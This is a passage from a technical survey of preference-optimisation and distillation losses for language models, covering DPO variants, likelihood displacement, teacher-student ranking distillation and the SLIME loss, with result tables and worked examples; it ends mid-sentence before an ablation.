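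(1 − e)Φ(u) + eΦ(−u) = (1 − 2e)Φ(u) + eC

As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, a symmetric loss such as the sigmoid ranks any two reward models in the same order as it would on clean labels. Nishimori and colleagues extend the result to annotators who systematically favour one source, such as a particular model. However, a symmetric loss has almost no gradient on a pair that the reward model misorders badly, even when the label is right.

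The argument does not cover labelling errors that depend on the content of the pair. In one test in *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), the reversed labels favoured shorter responses. When at least 20% of labels were reversed in this way, Dr.DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, did worse than plain DPO.

Mohri and Zhong tested the loss shapes on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with γ = 1 and a deliberately small LoRA module. After 550 steps, ranking accuracy was 71.6% for the logistic loss, 94.5% for IPO's squared loss and 99.7% for the cubic hinge. Annotators disagree too often for 99.7% to be plausible on new human comparisons; the Llama 2 reward model reached only about 80% on its clearest held-out pairs. The 99.7% was probably measured on training pairs, in which case the model has also learned to fit wrong labels.

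Step size may also explain part of the difference. The experiment used one learning rate throughout, but at γ = 1 the gradient weight for a pair with equal scores is 12 with the cubic hinge and 0.73 with the logistic loss. Tang and colleagues chose a suitable β for each of six losses and found little difference between the losses' best results.

High ranking accuracy does not guarantee good responses either. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy and win rate rose together early in DPO training, but later the win rate fell while accuracy kept rising.

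### Results on ordinary preference data

Mohri and Zhong compared SA-DPO with DPO and SimPO on two datasets, using LoRA and five runs per method. They trained Llama-3-8B on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Argilla DPO-Mix-7k, a smaller mixed dataset. They split the test pairs at the median semantic distance into "distinct" and "ambiguous" halves. They also defined a hard subset, the most similar 20% of test pairs.

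| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, distinct | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| Llama, ambiguous | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Llama, hard subset | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen, distinct | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Qwen, ambiguous | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

SA-DPO had the highest accuracy in every row, and it led SimPO on the main splits by 1.0 to 1.3 points, which is more than the variation between runs. Its 11-point lead over DPO on the hard subset is surprising, because those pairs have the smallest margins and so almost the same loss as in DPO. The averages imply that SA-DPO did worse than DPO on the other ambiguous pairs, by about 4 points if the hard subset is a fifth of all test pairs, or by half a point if it is a fifth of the ambiguous half.

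The comparison does not isolate the effect of varying the margin, because Mohri and Zhong did not include DPO with a constant margin of 0.7. SimPO differs from DPO in more than its margin, and they tuned it with β fixed at 1, below the values that Meng and colleagues used.

To test the quality of generated text, Mohri and Zhong had the Qwen models answer 200 conversational prompts in the style of MT-Bench. PairRM, a ranking model, placed SA-DPO's answer above DPO's in 58.5% of comparisons. With 200 prompts, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so SA-DPO probably did better by PairRM's rankings, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. Mohri and Zhong did not directly compare SA-DPO's answers with SimPO's in this test.

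Mohri and Zhong also measured how often the Qwen models' score gaps exceeded a target margin on test pairs. DPO met the target on 58.0% of pairs, SimPO on 63.0% and SA-DPO on 72.3%. They take this as evidence that SA-DPO sets targets the model can meet. But the measure favours a method trained to meet margins, and plain DPO has none. The three methods' ranking accuracies were much closer, at about 75%, 76% and 77%. The scores are also on different scales. With β = 1, a gap of 0.7 is a difference of 0.7 nats per token in SimPO, but a shift of 0.7 nats over the whole response in SA-DPO.

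## Distillation: the teacher's score gap as the student's margin

For SA-DPO, Mohri and Zhong suggest a teacher's reward gap as one possible target margin. This is a form of distillation, in which a small student model learns from the outputs or scores of a larger teacher. Annotators grade a preference in a few coarse steps, but a teacher that scores responses gives an exact gap, t, for every pair. The designer then decides how much of t to pass on:

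- **The order.** The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−u)), uses only which response the teacher scored higher.
- **The exact gap.** The squared error, (t − u)², is zero only when the student's gap u equals t.
- **A minimum gap.** The capped hinge, max(0, min(t, c) − u), is zero once u reaches either t or the cap c, whichever is smaller.

Suppose the teacher's gap is 4, the cap is 2 and the student's gap is 1.5. The logistic loss is 0.20, the squared error 6.25 and the capped hinge 0.5. The table shows how the losses change with the student's gap and gives gradient weights in brackets.

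| Student's gap | Order | Exact gap | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.31 (0.73) | 25 (10) | 3 (1) |
| 1.5 | 0.20 (0.18) | 6.25 (5) | 0.5 (1) |
| 2.5 | 0.08 (0.08) | 2.25 (3) | 0 (0) |
| 6 | 0.002 (0.002) | 4 (−4) | 0 (0) |

A small student has limited capacity, and the three losses use it differently. To minimize the squared error, the student must match the size of every teacher gap. If the teacher's gap is 4 and the student's is 1.5, the student already has the pair in the right order, yet the pair's weight is 5. A pair that the teacher separates by 0.5 and the student misorders by 0.5 has a weight of only 2. The logistic loss requires only the right order, but it treats a teacher gap of 0.1 like a gap of 4, so the student also works on distinctions the teacher barely makes. The capped hinge requires a student gap of only 0.1 on that near-tie and never more than 2 on any pair.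 Because of the cap, the student can't learn the difference between a teacher gap of 2 and one of 10.

### PLaD: teacher output against student output

Many teachers are available only through a service that returns text, with no scores. For language generation, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *PLaD*, therefore assumed the order instead of measuring it:

1. Fine-tune the teacher and the student on half of the training data.
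2. For each prompt in the other half, sample one output from each model.
3. Mark the teacher's output as chosen and the student's as rejected.
4. Train the student with SLiC-HF's hinge loss on its own log-likelihoods, with a target margin of 1 and no supervised term.

A second version multiplies the target margin by the difference in quality between the two outputs, measured by how closely each resembles a human-written reference. The two versions scored within half a point of each other in all four tests, so varying the margin had no clear effect.

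The tests used Reddit summaries and helpfulness dialogues. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 was the teacher for the 7-billion version, and the 2.7-billion GPT-Neo was the teacher for the 1.3-billion version. The table gives the share of outputs that a reward model scored higher than the human-written reference. The last row shows how often a reward model scored the teacher's output higher than the student's on the prompts used for distillation.

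| | LLaMA-2, summaries | LLaMA-2, dialogue | GPT-Neo, summaries | GPT-Neo, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 45.3% | 27.0% | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| Student before distillation | 33.4% | 25.6% | 11.5% | 8.7% |
| Student trained only to imitate teacher outputs | 37.9% | 26.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Best other distillation method | 38.4% | 26.6% | 13.7% | 9.8% |
| PLaD | 40.5% | 27.7% | 14.8% | 10.4% |
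| Teacher preferred to student | 64.9% | 54.0% | 60.8% | 55.2% |

The imitation-only student was also trained on the teacher's outputs, but without rejected outputs to compare them with. PLaD's lead of 1.1 to 2.5 points over it suggests that training on comparisons helps, much as it did in SLiC-HF. Output lengths were similar across methods. On LLaMA-2 dialogue, PLaD's student scored higher than its teacher, but by only about one standard error. PLaD's lead over other methods also depends partly on the judge: on LLaMA-2 summaries, its lead over the best alternative fell from 2.1 points to 0.75 when GPT-3.5 replaced the reward model.

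### When the teacher's output is not better

The reward model scored the rejected text higher in 35% of the LLaMA-2 summary pairs and 46% of the dialogue pairs, which suggests that those pairs were mislabelled. These shares are rough, because the reward model matches human choices only about 70% of the time. On a mislabelled pair, the hinge loss applies its full gradient until the student scores the worse text above the better one by the target margin.

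Among pairs that the student can't tell apart, right and wrong labels partly cancel. With 65% of labels right, the net push is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 of what clean labels would give. With 54% right, it is 0.08. The results loosely fit this pattern. LLaMA-2's win rate rose by 7.0 points on summaries and 2.1 on dialogue, although the two tasks also differ in other ways.

Correcting the labels helped less than one would expect from these figures. When Zhang and colleagues reordered pairs by reward model score, the student's win rate improved only slightly. They conclude that unchecked pairs are a good, efficient substitute for reordered ones. The small improvement may also be because much of PLaD's gain comes from making the student's text more like the teacher's in general, which does not require every label to be right.

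The assumption should also become less accurate as the student improves, because PLaD samples the student's outputs only once, before distillation. Zhang and colleagues warn that a very carefully trained student may already match its teacher, which would limit how much the method can achieve. They suggest repeating the procedure with new outputs.

### Rejected responses from smaller models

Even with correct labels, the student's own output may be a poor choice of rejected response. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 students with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code. The students first imitated GPT-4o's solutions to about 76,000 problems, then trained with DPO on about 24,000 others. The chosen responses were GPT-4o solutions that had passed verification, and each rejected response had failed at least one test. For each student, only the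 source of the rejected responses varied.

The table gives the average share of solutions that passed on 5,000 new problems. The last three columns show the results of DPO with rejected responses from different models.

| Student | After imitation | More imitation, no DPO | Original student | Student after imitation | Smaller Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6% | 56.3% | 54.6% | 52.7% | 57.4–58.5% |
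| 14B | 60.2% | 60.9% | 59.6% | 58.2% | 61.6–62.6% |
| 32B | 62.9% | 64.5% | 63.9% | 63.1% | 64.7–65.5% |
| 72B | 65.2% | 65.0% | 65.9% | 65.1% | 66.7–67.5% |

The 7B and 14B students performed worse after DPO training against their own failures than before it. All 18 combinations with a smaller Qwen model did better than either kind of self-generated response, and generating the smaller models' responses took an estimated 0.9% to 50% as much computation. In a mixing experiment, the 14B student's pass rate rose steadily from 59.7% to 63.3% as responses from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model replaced its own.

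The maths results are less uniform. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the 14B student scored 81.3% when trained with rejected responses from its original version and 83.2% with those from a 3B model. The 72B student, however, scored 91.8% with its own rejected responses and slightly less, 91.5% to 91.7%, with those from three of the four smaller Qwen models.

Cai and colleagues suggest that a student's own failures are often near misses, so similar to a correct solution that DPO has little to contrast. To test this, they took several wrong answers to each problem from the same model and selected those with either high or low probability under the 14B student's reference model, matched for length and the share of tests passed. With answers from a 1.5B model, training on the low-probability ones led to a pass rate of 63.1%, compared with 61.9% for the high-probability ones. A larger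 difference in quality therefore can't explain the gain, at least if quality is measured by the tests.

The rejected text must still resemble real answers. For the three larger students, using random text of the same length as the rejected text was barely better than extra imitation. At every size, students trained with wrong code written for other problems as the rejected text scored 0.7 to 1.3 points higher than those trained with random text.

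These results don't show that PLaD would improve with rejected responses from smaller models. PLaD uses no reference model, and its hinge loss stops widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores once it reaches 1, whereas DPO's logistic loss keeps widening it. Rejected responses that are nearly as good as the chosen ones may therefore do less harm in PLaD.

### Order-only distillation

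Han, Wu and Huang (2026), in *Order-Only On-Policy Distillation*, compared training a student on a teacher's ranking with training it on the teacher's exact probabilities. Their task was also language generation, but they ranked single tokens instead of whole responses. The student writes a solution to a maths problem. At each position in the solution, the teacher ranks its eight most probable next tokens, and a logistic loss trains the student to score each token above the one ranked just below it. The baseline trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the same eight tokens.

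Both methods used Qwen3 models. The table gives average accuracy over three maths competitions.

| Teacher and student | Student before | Probabilities | Order only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B to 8B | 62.2% | 64.0% | 64.6% |
| 14B to 4B | 61.5% | 60.9% | 63.2% |
| 8B to 4B | 61.5% | 61.3% | 63.2% |
| 14B to 1.7B | 37.7% | 39.1% | 39.4% |
| 8B to 1.7B | 37.7% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| 4B to 1.7B | 37.7% | 38.0% | 40.9% |

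Each competition has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 1.1 points of the average. Most of the six gains are therefore modest, but all are in the same direction. With the 8B model as teacher and the 1.7B model as student, three other losses that used only the order also beat the baseline, by 1.3 to 2.5 points.

Exact values are a problem partly because their scale depends on the temperature, which divides all the teacher's scores before they become probabilities. At a temperature of 2, a score gap of 4 becomes 2, but the order of the scores stays the same. In the baseline, raising the temperature from 1 to 8 cut the 4B student's accuracy on one competition from 44.7% to 38.3% after three training steps, and no single temperature was best for every pair of models.

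Han and colleagues also argue that a small student can't reproduce the level of confidence in the teacher's exact probabilities. When the 8B model taught the 1.7B one, the order-only student ended up closer to the teacher's ranking than the baseline student did, but further from the teacher's probabilities. If so, the 14B and 1.7B models should benefit most because they differ most in size, but their gain was only 0.3 points. Han and colleagues suggest that when the size difference is this large, even the teacher's ranking is hard to learn.

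### Order and exact gaps in document ranking

The remaining results concern document ranking, where the student scores documents for a query and a search engine sorts them by score. The usual measure is nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents appear in the top ten results, especially near the top. It is given here on a scale of 0 to 100.

In *Harnessing Pairwise Ranking Prompting Through Sample-Efficient Ranking Distillation* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the teacher, PaLM 2-L, compared two passages at a time and picked the more relevant one. A Gemma student then learned from these choices, using the logistic loss, to score single passages. The control student learned from the same teacher's relevance scores for single passages.

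| Student | Single-passage scores | Order, all pairs | Order, 2% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1, 2B | 61.6 | 74.1 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 69.5 | 76.9 | 73.6 |
| Gemma 1, 7B | 67.9 | 70.5 | 71.3 |

Learning the order of passages worked better on average for all three students, though not in every year's data, and each figure comes from a single run. The teacher judged passages better when it compared them than when it scored them one at a time (76.2 against 73.7), so the students' gains may come partly from better labels, not only from learning order.

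In document ranking, Margin-MSE trains the student to match the teacher's exact score gap by penalizing the squared difference between their gaps. Gaps alone don't determine the scores, because adding a constant to every score leaves the gaps unchanged. *An Efficient Long-Context Ranking Architecture With Calibrated LLM Distillation* (Jouanneau, Jouffroy and Palyart, 2025) therefore adds the squared error on the scores themselves.

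Let e be the teacher's score minus the student's. Averaged over all pairs of documents for a query, the squared gap error is twice the variance of e. The squared score error is the variance of e plus the square of its mean. The combined loss is thus

3 × variance of e + (mean of e)²

Both parts are zero when the student copies the teacher exactly. Otherwise, the combination gives errors that differ between documents, which can change their order, three times the weight of a shift common to all documents.

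Their student ranks freelancers for a project, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the teacher. It has 45 million parameters.

| Loss | Mean average precision | Average distance from teacher's score |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 0.578 | 0.151 |
| Scores and gaps | 0.631 | 0.131 |
| Scores and a loss on the whole list | 0.627 | 0.140 |

The improvement may come partly from how the training batches were built. For the losses on gaps and lists, each batch contained freelancers with different scores for the same project, while the scores-only batches were random. Jouanneau and colleagues say that the combination beat Margin-MSE alone but give no figures. By "calibration" they mean closeness to Gemini's scores, so a student could be well calibrated in this sense and still repeat Gemini's errors.

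### Capped teacher margins

*Yuanbao-Reranker* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used the teacher's score gap, capped at 4, as the minimum gap for the student. The teacher, an 8-billion-parameter ranking model, scored groups of one relevant and three irrelevant documents. The student learned from the relevance labels and from a hinge loss on the pairs in each group. The hinge loss excluded pairs with a teacher gap of 0.2 or less and groups in which the teacher ranked an irrelevant document first.

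The main comparison trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student on about 2.75 million groups. The scores are nDCG@10 averaged over five sets of benchmarks.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 69.20 |
| Labels and squared error on capped gaps | 63.94 |
| Labels and capped hinge, relevant against irrelevant | 69.69 |
| Labels and capped hinge, all pairs | 70.43 |

The squared error pulls a gap back whenever the labels have pushed it past the target. If the targets are capped, it may also be impossible to match them all at once. For example, teacher scores of 2, −1 and −4 give gaps of 3, 3 and 6, which a cap of 4 reduces to 3, 3 and 4. No three scores have exactly those gaps, but the hinge loss is zero at gaps of 3, 3 and 6.

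Both problems depend on the cap. Uncapped gaps are always consistent with one another, and squared error would shrink the student's gaps only where they exceed the teacher's. In this comparison, Xu and colleagues did not include uncapped squared error, an uncapped hinge, or a loss that uses only the order. The result therefore shows that a cap works much better with a hinge than with squared error, but it does not show that capping works better than using the full gap or the order alone.

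Most of the hinge's benefit came from pairs of irrelevant documents, which all have the same label. On 1,000 new groups, the student trained on labels alone put the three irrelevant documents in the teacher's order 36.4% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the student trained with the hinge. Both ranked the relevant document above an irrelevant one in 99.7% of pairs.

The 4-billion-parameter student scored 72.64, almost level with its teacher's 72.68. Xu and colleagues then averaged its parameters with those from other training runs, and the released model scored 73.63.

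### Students with better calibration than their teachers

In *DecisionRank* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), document-ranking students were also better calibrated than their teachers, this time against human relevance grades. One 8-billion-parameter student learned from Qwen3.8-27B and another from Gemma-4-31B. For pairs of documents with different grades, each student had a lower ECE than its teacher on both TREC DL, a web search benchmark, and BRIGHT, which requires more reasoning.

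One of the two loss terms is RankNet's logistic loss on the order of the teacher's ranked list, with more weight on pairs that matter most near the top. The other uses KL divergence to match the teacher's probabilities for which document should come next, given those the student has already placed. The student therefore learns some of the teacher's confidence as well as its order, although no part of the training was aimed at calibration.

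The logistic loss could improve calibration by averaging out the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher is 95% confident about every pair but right only 75% of the time, and the student can't tell these pairs apart. The teacher's gap is then 2.94 in the right direction on three-quarters of the pairs and 2.94 in the wrong direction on the rest. The losses settle at different levels of confidence:

| What the student learns from | Student's gap | Student's confidence |
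|---|---|---|
| Order, logistic loss | 1.10 | 75% |
| Exact gap, squared error | 1.47 | 81% |
| Minimum gap, hinge capped at 2 | 2 | 88% |

With only two documents left, the KL term in *DecisionRank* also settles at 81%. In this example, every loss makes the student less overconfident than its teacher, and the logistic loss on order removes the overconfidence completely.

The averaging works only if the student can't tell the pairs apart. Otherwise it can fit each of the teacher's mistakes separately.

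Better ranking alone does not explain the lower ECE. The student taught by Qwen3.8 ranked documents better than its teacher on TREC DL (64.3 vs. 63.0) but slightly worse on BRIGHT (36.9 vs. 37.4). The teacher also writes out a ranked list, while the student scores all the documents at once, and this difference could affect the probabilities that ECE compares. Wu, Yu and colleagues compared the ECE of finished models. To isolate the effect of the loss, they would need to train the same student with each loss term separately and measure the ECE of each version.

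## SLIME: when the gap grows but the preferred response becomes less likely

A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so training can reduce it while making the chosen response less likely. In this example the scores are log-probabilities:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −50 | −52 | 2 |
| After training | −60 | −80 | 20 |

DPO's loss depends on how far the gap has moved from its starting value. With β = 0.1, the loss in this example falls from 0.69 to 0.15, even though the chosen response has become about 22,000 (e^10) times less likely. If that response has 50 tokens, each is about 18% less likely on average. Log-probabilities of −40 for the chosen response and −60 for the rejected one would have given the same gap and the same loss.

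*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can keep lowering the loss by pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero, whatever happens to the chosen one. A log-probability cannot exceed 0, so the chosen response's can rise by at most 50 here, while the rejected response's can fall without limit. The loss can therefore decrease even as the chosen response becomes less likely. The gradient still pushes the chosen response's score up, but the parameters that the two responses share cause it to fall.

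### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out how one small training step changes each response. Let a and b be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. A DPO step moves the parameters in the direction a − b, so to a first approximation

change in chosen log-probability = C × (‖a‖² − a·b)

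change in rejected log-probability = C × (a·b − ‖b‖²)

C is a positive number that combines the step size, β and the gradient weight, and the table uses C = 1. The inner product a·b is large when raising one response's probability also raises the other's. The chosen response becomes more likely only if a·b is below ‖a‖², and the rejected one becomes less likely only if a·b is below ‖b‖². Yuan, Zeng and colleagues call this dependence "gradient entanglement".

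| ‖a‖² | ‖b‖² | a·b | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 | +9 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The gap grows in every row because its change is ‖a − b‖². In practice, both responses often become less likely, since the rejected response tends to have the larger gradient.

Shared words make the inner product large. For example, the chosen response might be "Positive sentiment" and the rejected one "Negative sentiment". The loss pushes the probability of "sentiment" up after "Positive" and down after "Negative". Each push is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If p is 90% after "Positive" and 80% after "Negative", the upward push is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.2. If the two contexts share the same parameters, the net push is −0.1, and "sentiment" becomes less likely after both words.

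Yuan, Zeng and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen response gained probability when each answer was a single word. It lost probability when the same word followed both answers, and lost more when several shared words did. But the measured inner products were still below the threshold in the cases where it lost probability, so the formula wrongly predicted a gain. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues suggest this is because the first-order approximation is too loose. Their account is therefore better at explaining why shared words matter than at predicting when a response will become less likely.

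### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use "likelihood displacement" to mean that the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls as the loss falls. They found it even when the chosen and rejected responses shared no words, in experiments that trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token responses. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The table gives the largest drop in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

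| Model | Chosen, rejected | Chosen token's probability | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 99% to 3% | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 98% to 39% | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 65% to 44% | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 85% to 1% | "Yes", "yes" |

Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, as when "yes" replaces "Yes". Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if those responses are much worse, as when a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" starts answering "Yes".

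Yuan, Zeng and colleagues had proved that a single chosen token gains probability when training changes only the model's last layer. Training a full model also changes the vector that represents the text so far. The model scores each possible next token by the inner product of this vector and the token's own vector. Training moves the text's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

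In an invented example, the vectors are (3, 0) for "No", (4, 2) for "Never" and (−3, 0) for "Yes", where the first number measures negation. "No" minus "Never" is (−1, −2). A step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −3, "Never" by −8 and "Yes" by +3. "Never" is the more negative word, so moving away from it also moves the model away from "No" and towards "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, CHES. It equals A·B − ‖A‖², where A and B are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the chosen and rejected responses. This has the same form as the gradient condition, with internal vectors in place of gradients. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with CHES scores that differed between groups. The higher a group's score, the more the likelihood of its chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. The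 number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the fall.

The most serious failure came from training chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote both responses to every prompt, and for more than 70% of prompts both were refusals. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept.

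### Later work on the causes

Research in 2025 and 2026 confirmed the fall in the chosen response's probability and added further explanations. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found it on test data as well as training pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that an update on one pair also changes the probability of similar responses in other pairs, so training on other pairs may make a chosen response less likely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traced much of the fall to a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply.

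The fall may also be unavoidable on average. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument that if the chosen responses are typical samples from the reference model, the average of log(π / π_ref) over them is the negative of a KL divergence, so it is never positive. This applies only to the average over everything the reference model might write. A policy could still raise the probability of the particular responses in a finite dataset, or of chosen responses that are better than the reference model's usual ones.

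In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) found a problem in DPO's objective. DPO's derivation penalises divergence from the reference model over all possible responses, but they proved that the same loss also follows from an objective that penalises it only on responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as any inside it, the optimal policy for this narrower objective gives each training response at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries, 99.63% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass over the data became even less likely in each of the next three.

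### When a fall is harmless

A lower likelihood does little harm when many responses are acceptable and the chosen one is only a decent example. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, then evaluated the models' answers to 433 varied prompts with a reward model. The models often did best when they gave the chosen responses intermediate likelihoods, and models with somewhat lower likelihoods wrote more varied text.

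They identified two signs that the fall in likelihood has gone too far. With DPO and IPO, the entropy of the ten most probable next tokens rose and then dropped, as other tokens overtook those in the chosen responses. The drop often began when the win rate started to decline. With the hinge loss, the combined probability of the ten most probable tokens shrank, which made the text more random.

For factual questions, which have fewer good answers, higher likelihood was associated with better recall. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about maths and reasoning, where earlier studies found that DPO often lowers performance. A drop in likelihood also matters when the preferred response is a refusal, because much of the lost probability can go to harmful answers.

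### DPO-Positive and other penalties

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, penalises the policy when the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model. Pang and colleagues give its loss as

loss = −log σ(u − βλ × max(0, log π_ref(chosen) − log π(chosen)))

In the opening example, u is 1.8 and the chosen log-probability has fallen by 10. With β = 0.1 and λ = 5, the penalty is 5, which raises the loss from DPO's 0.15 to 3.24. (A method by Sun is also abbreviated DPOP, but it penalises the response that the reference model itself would write.)

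While the penalty is active, it multiplies the chosen response's gradient by 1 + λ. Because of gradient entanglement, this can make the rejected response more likely too. With ‖a‖² = 4, ‖b‖² = 9 and a·b = 5, the chosen response becomes more likely only if the multiplier exceeds 1.25, and the rejected one becomes less likely only if it is below 1.8. At λ = 5 the multiplier is 6, so the chosen response gains 19 and the rejected one gains 21, which narrows the gap.

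Yuan, Zeng and colleagues suggest scaling the two gradients to the same length, which to a first approximation would make the preferred response more likely and the other less likely. The drawback is that the trainer must compute the two gradients separately.

Pipano and colleagues propose SquaredPO, which divides β for each response by π / π_ref, so a response that has become less likely gets a larger β. In their summarisation experiment, chosen responses still became less likely, but by a smaller amount. The table gives win rates against the model before training.

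| Passes over the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the damage from overtraining, but it was never much better than the starting model. Pipano and colleagues used settings typical for DPO and did not tune SquaredPO.

### Adding a supervised term

Adding a supervised term on the chosen response, as SLiC-HF does, also strengthens the push to raise that response's likelihood. In the experiments by Yuan, Zeng and colleagues on Reddit summaries, all four methods with a supervised term or a penalty like DPO-Positive's raised the likelihood of the chosen response. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, a supervised term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data raised the refusal rate more.

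These remedies can also cancel much of DPO's gain. Pang and colleagues compared them by training a Llama-3-8B model on UltraFeedback. Before preference training, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.7%. DPO raised it to 9.4%, but DPO-Positive raised it only to 4.5% and DPO with a supervised term only to 4.3%. Dropping the 10% of pairs that CHES scored as most similar gave 8.1%. Pang and colleagues report one result for each modified loss, so a weaker penalty or supervised term might have done better.

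Keeping the chosen responses likely does not protect other abilities either. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 549 pairs about financial filings, using length-normalised DPO with a supervised term. The likelihood of the chosen responses stayed about level, and at least 96% of the growth in the gap came from the rejected responses becoming less likely. The table shows averages over eight runs on three tasks.

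| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in the right answer's log-probability, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three fields from a filing | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.15 |
| Write a call to a search tool | 98.8% | 95.2% | −1.04 |
| Pick one of five labels | 93.8% | 63.6% | −1.47 |

Accuracy on the tool-call task fell by only 3.5 points, although the right answers became much less likely. The comparison is rough because Yuan measured accuracy on a compressed version of the model and log-probabilities on an uncompressed one. Most of the chosen responses in training were long analyses, which may explain why the model got worse at giving a bare label. Yuan did not train a model without the supervised term, so the experiment does not show whether the term limited the damage or added to it.

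### SLIME's loss

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine a supervised term with a limit on how far the rejected response can fall. SLIME stands for Stabilized Likelihood Implicit Margin Enforcement. It uses no reference model, and its loss has three parts:

loss = 0.1 × anchor + 0.1 × floor + ranking

anchor = −(average log-probability of the chosen response's tokens)

floor = average over the rejected response's tokens of softplus(−log p − 1.25)^2.5

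ranking = max(0, 1.5 − d) × σ(−2.5 × (d − 1))

Here p is a token's probability, d is the gap between the two responses' average log-probabilities, and softplus(x) = log(1 + e^x) is a smooth version of max(0, x). The numbers are the default settings. The ranking term is a hinge loss with a "hard margin" of 1.5, multiplied by a logistic factor centred on a "soft margin" of 1.

| Gap d | Ranking loss | Gradient weight |
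|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.48 | 1.03 |
| 0 | 1.39 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1.4 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 1.5 or more | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary hinge loss would keep a weight of 1 until the gap reached the target. The hard margin, 1.5 nats per token, is also large compared with the targets tuned for SimPO, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.80 nats. To meet this margin, the chosen response's tokens must be about 4.5 times as probable on average as the rejected one's.

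The anchor is too weak to guarantee that the chosen response becomes more likely. At a gap of 0, it raises the push on the chosen response from 1.19 to 1.29, which is 1.08 times the push on the rejected response. With the gradients in the DPO-Positive example, that ratio would have to be at least 1.25. The anchor matters more near the hard margin, where the ranking term shrinks.

The floor can raise the ratio further by weakening the downward push on the rejected response. It hardly affects a token with a probability of 90%, but at about 2% it cancels a downward push of 1. At 1% its upward push is 1.5, which is more than the ranking term can exert. Training will therefore make some very unlikely tokens in rejected responses more likely, even if they were unlikely because they were wrong.

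### SLIME's results

Afanasyev and Iov fine-tuned three base models on a third of UltraFeedback, then used the rest for preference training with LoRA. The table gives MT-Bench scores, with Arena-Hard scores in brackets.

| Model | Before preference training | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 4.56 (7.5) | 4.92 (11.1) | 4.22 (7.6) | 5.49 (9.7) |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.40 (32.1) | 5.30 (39.0) | 5.72 (25.8) | 5.93 (39.8) |
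| Gemma3-4B | 4.71 (7.6) | 5.15 (11.8) | 5.03 (0.7) | 6.15 (13.1) |

SLIME had the highest MT-Bench score on all three models. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored higher with Llama, and SLIME's leads over DPO on the other two models were within the margin of error. SimPO may have done poorly partly because Afanasyev and Iov used γ = 0.2 for every model, which is lower than all four values in the original SimPO experiments.

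They then removed one part of the loss at a time on Gemma:

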